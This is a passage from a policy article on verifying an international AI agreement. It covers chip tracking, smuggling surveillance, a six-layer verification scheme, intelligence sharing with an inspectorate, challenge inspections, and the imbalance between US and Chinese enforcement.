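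The draft also calls for monitoring AI chips from the fabrication of processors and memory, through packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared cluster. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. These rules would cover Chinese factories, whose output outsiders now have to estimate from wafers and memory stacks. States would have to announce every transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, so unannounced servers in transit would stand out.

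Third countries would have to declare the clusters on their own territory. Singapore, which now treats its server case only as fraud, would itself be obliged to find out where the servers went. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips, but Taiwan is harder to include because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States, and suggest a similar arrangement.

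These duties alone would not reveal chips smuggled before the agreement began. The draft puts those already in China at 100,000 to 1 million H100s. It asks intelligence agencies and police to watch smuggling networks, informal resellers and repair shops. Repair shops are worth watching because Nvidia does not service smuggled systems, so their owners have to take them elsewhere. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers, but the draft would mostly limit this to a state's own territory because foreign sting operations would raise objections about sovereignty.

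Scher and colleagues rate black-market monitoring as very useful to international inspectors for clusters of between 16 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, which includes the sizes that satellites tend to miss, though this rating is their judgement and not based on a trial. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer records. But they note that if every new chip is tracked, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. Intelligence that agencies collect before anyone signs, including files on today's smugglers, would therefore be especially valuable.

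### A violator who knows the methods

A government planning to cheat could read these proposals and prepare for them. It could buy chips before the agreement took effect, pay for them from its own budget, tell universities to stop publishing tenders, and forbid lenders to list serial numbers in public filings. Much of the public evidence on chip diversion exists because buyers did not bother with such precautions or had a commercial reason not to. The detection rates that analysts assume for smuggling are probably too high to apply to a secret state program.

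The draft treaty forbids states from splitting up clusters to get below the limit or rotating chips between sites to avoid inspectors, but inspectors would still have to detect these violations.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes a determined violator and therefore proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect a violation even if the others fail. The layers that depend on people could start sooner than the technical ones, which need years of development.

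The scheme treats ordinary procurement evidence (information from data centre suppliers, financial audits and inspections of suspected sites) only as a supplement, because a capable state could get round these checks. It gives more weight to records of who has held each chip since it left the factory, which are part of its technical layers.

Supplementary checks can still force a violator to involve more people. For example, a state that hid a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies able to build it, and an employee might reveal the project. Developing a model can also involve many people. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. But a government could use a smaller, carefully watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers needed. Any one insider may also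 know very little, as in Khan's network, where each workshop made only some of the parts.

The six-layer scheme is designed to find projects that use thousands of chips for months, not installations as small as two servers.

### Who receives the intelligence

An international inspectorate would probably have no spies of its own. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from its members' intelligence agencies, and they expect the same for AI, partly because states would not want to authorise an international body to spy on them. Members gave the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment work. The IAEA also relied on members' intelligence when it demanded a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, which North Korea refused.

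Inspectors who rely on intelligence from member states need their own records to check it against. The IAEA was able to compare the CIA's claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes with Iraq's earlier declaration of similar tubes for rockets. A chip register could serve the same purpose. If a member reported 2,000 hidden chips in a warehouse, inspectors could first check whether the serial numbers matched those of a declared cluster that had recently moved.

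The draft treaty creates a technical body with a division to receive intelligence, while the United States and China each continue their own verification. The body must give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered. If an American agency passes it a report from an informant at a reseller in Shenzhen, China gets the report too and may work out who wrote it. The agency might therefore share only an address or a serial number, or nothing at all. The draft also promises to protect secrets and whistleblowers' identities, which is hard to reconcile with unfiltered sharing.

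It could also ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search vehicles leaving the site. Each country would receive at most 20 such visits a year, so inspectors would need good intelligence to choose among thousands of buildings.

But a challenge inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The proposal describes the procedure as modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The other side would learn something from a refusal, but not the location of any chips.

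Smaller states would have to rely on the United States and China. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could trust each of them to check on the other, because each has an interest in catching the other. That would work only while they remained rivals. If they privately agreed to overlook each other's violations, a country with weak intelligence services might never find out.

### Whether one side's enforcement can be neutral

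China could object that American export enforcement is a poor basis for verification, since its purpose is to keep advanced chips from China. Washington has also changed the rules during trade negotiations, for example by suspending the restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A neutral inspector would have to apply the same standard regardless of trade talks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that national intelligence is "more adversarial, harder for third parties to verify" than whistleblower programs or interviews.

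If both countries relied on their own procurement intelligence, the United States would also know much more about China's chips than China would know about America's. American officials can demand sales records from Nvidia and ask allied governments for help. China cannot demand those records, and an American company that buys chips at home creates no customs entry for Chinese analysts to find.

Equal access to registers and factory records would correct some of this imbalance. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors check samples of the sales data, which would let China test American declarations without seeing every American chip company's full customer list. Separating evidence that anyone can check from one government's opinion would also help. A Chinese or Brazilian inspector can read a serial number off a rack as well as an American can, but has much less to examine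 in the US finding that Megaspeed poses a "significant risk" of diversion.

Export enforcement could discourage companies from declaring their chips honestly. A Chinese company that registered its smuggled Blackwells would be giving American prosecutors the serial numbers they need to trace the brokers, and perhaps to charge the company itself. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, and the United States would give up some prosecutions to get a more complete count.
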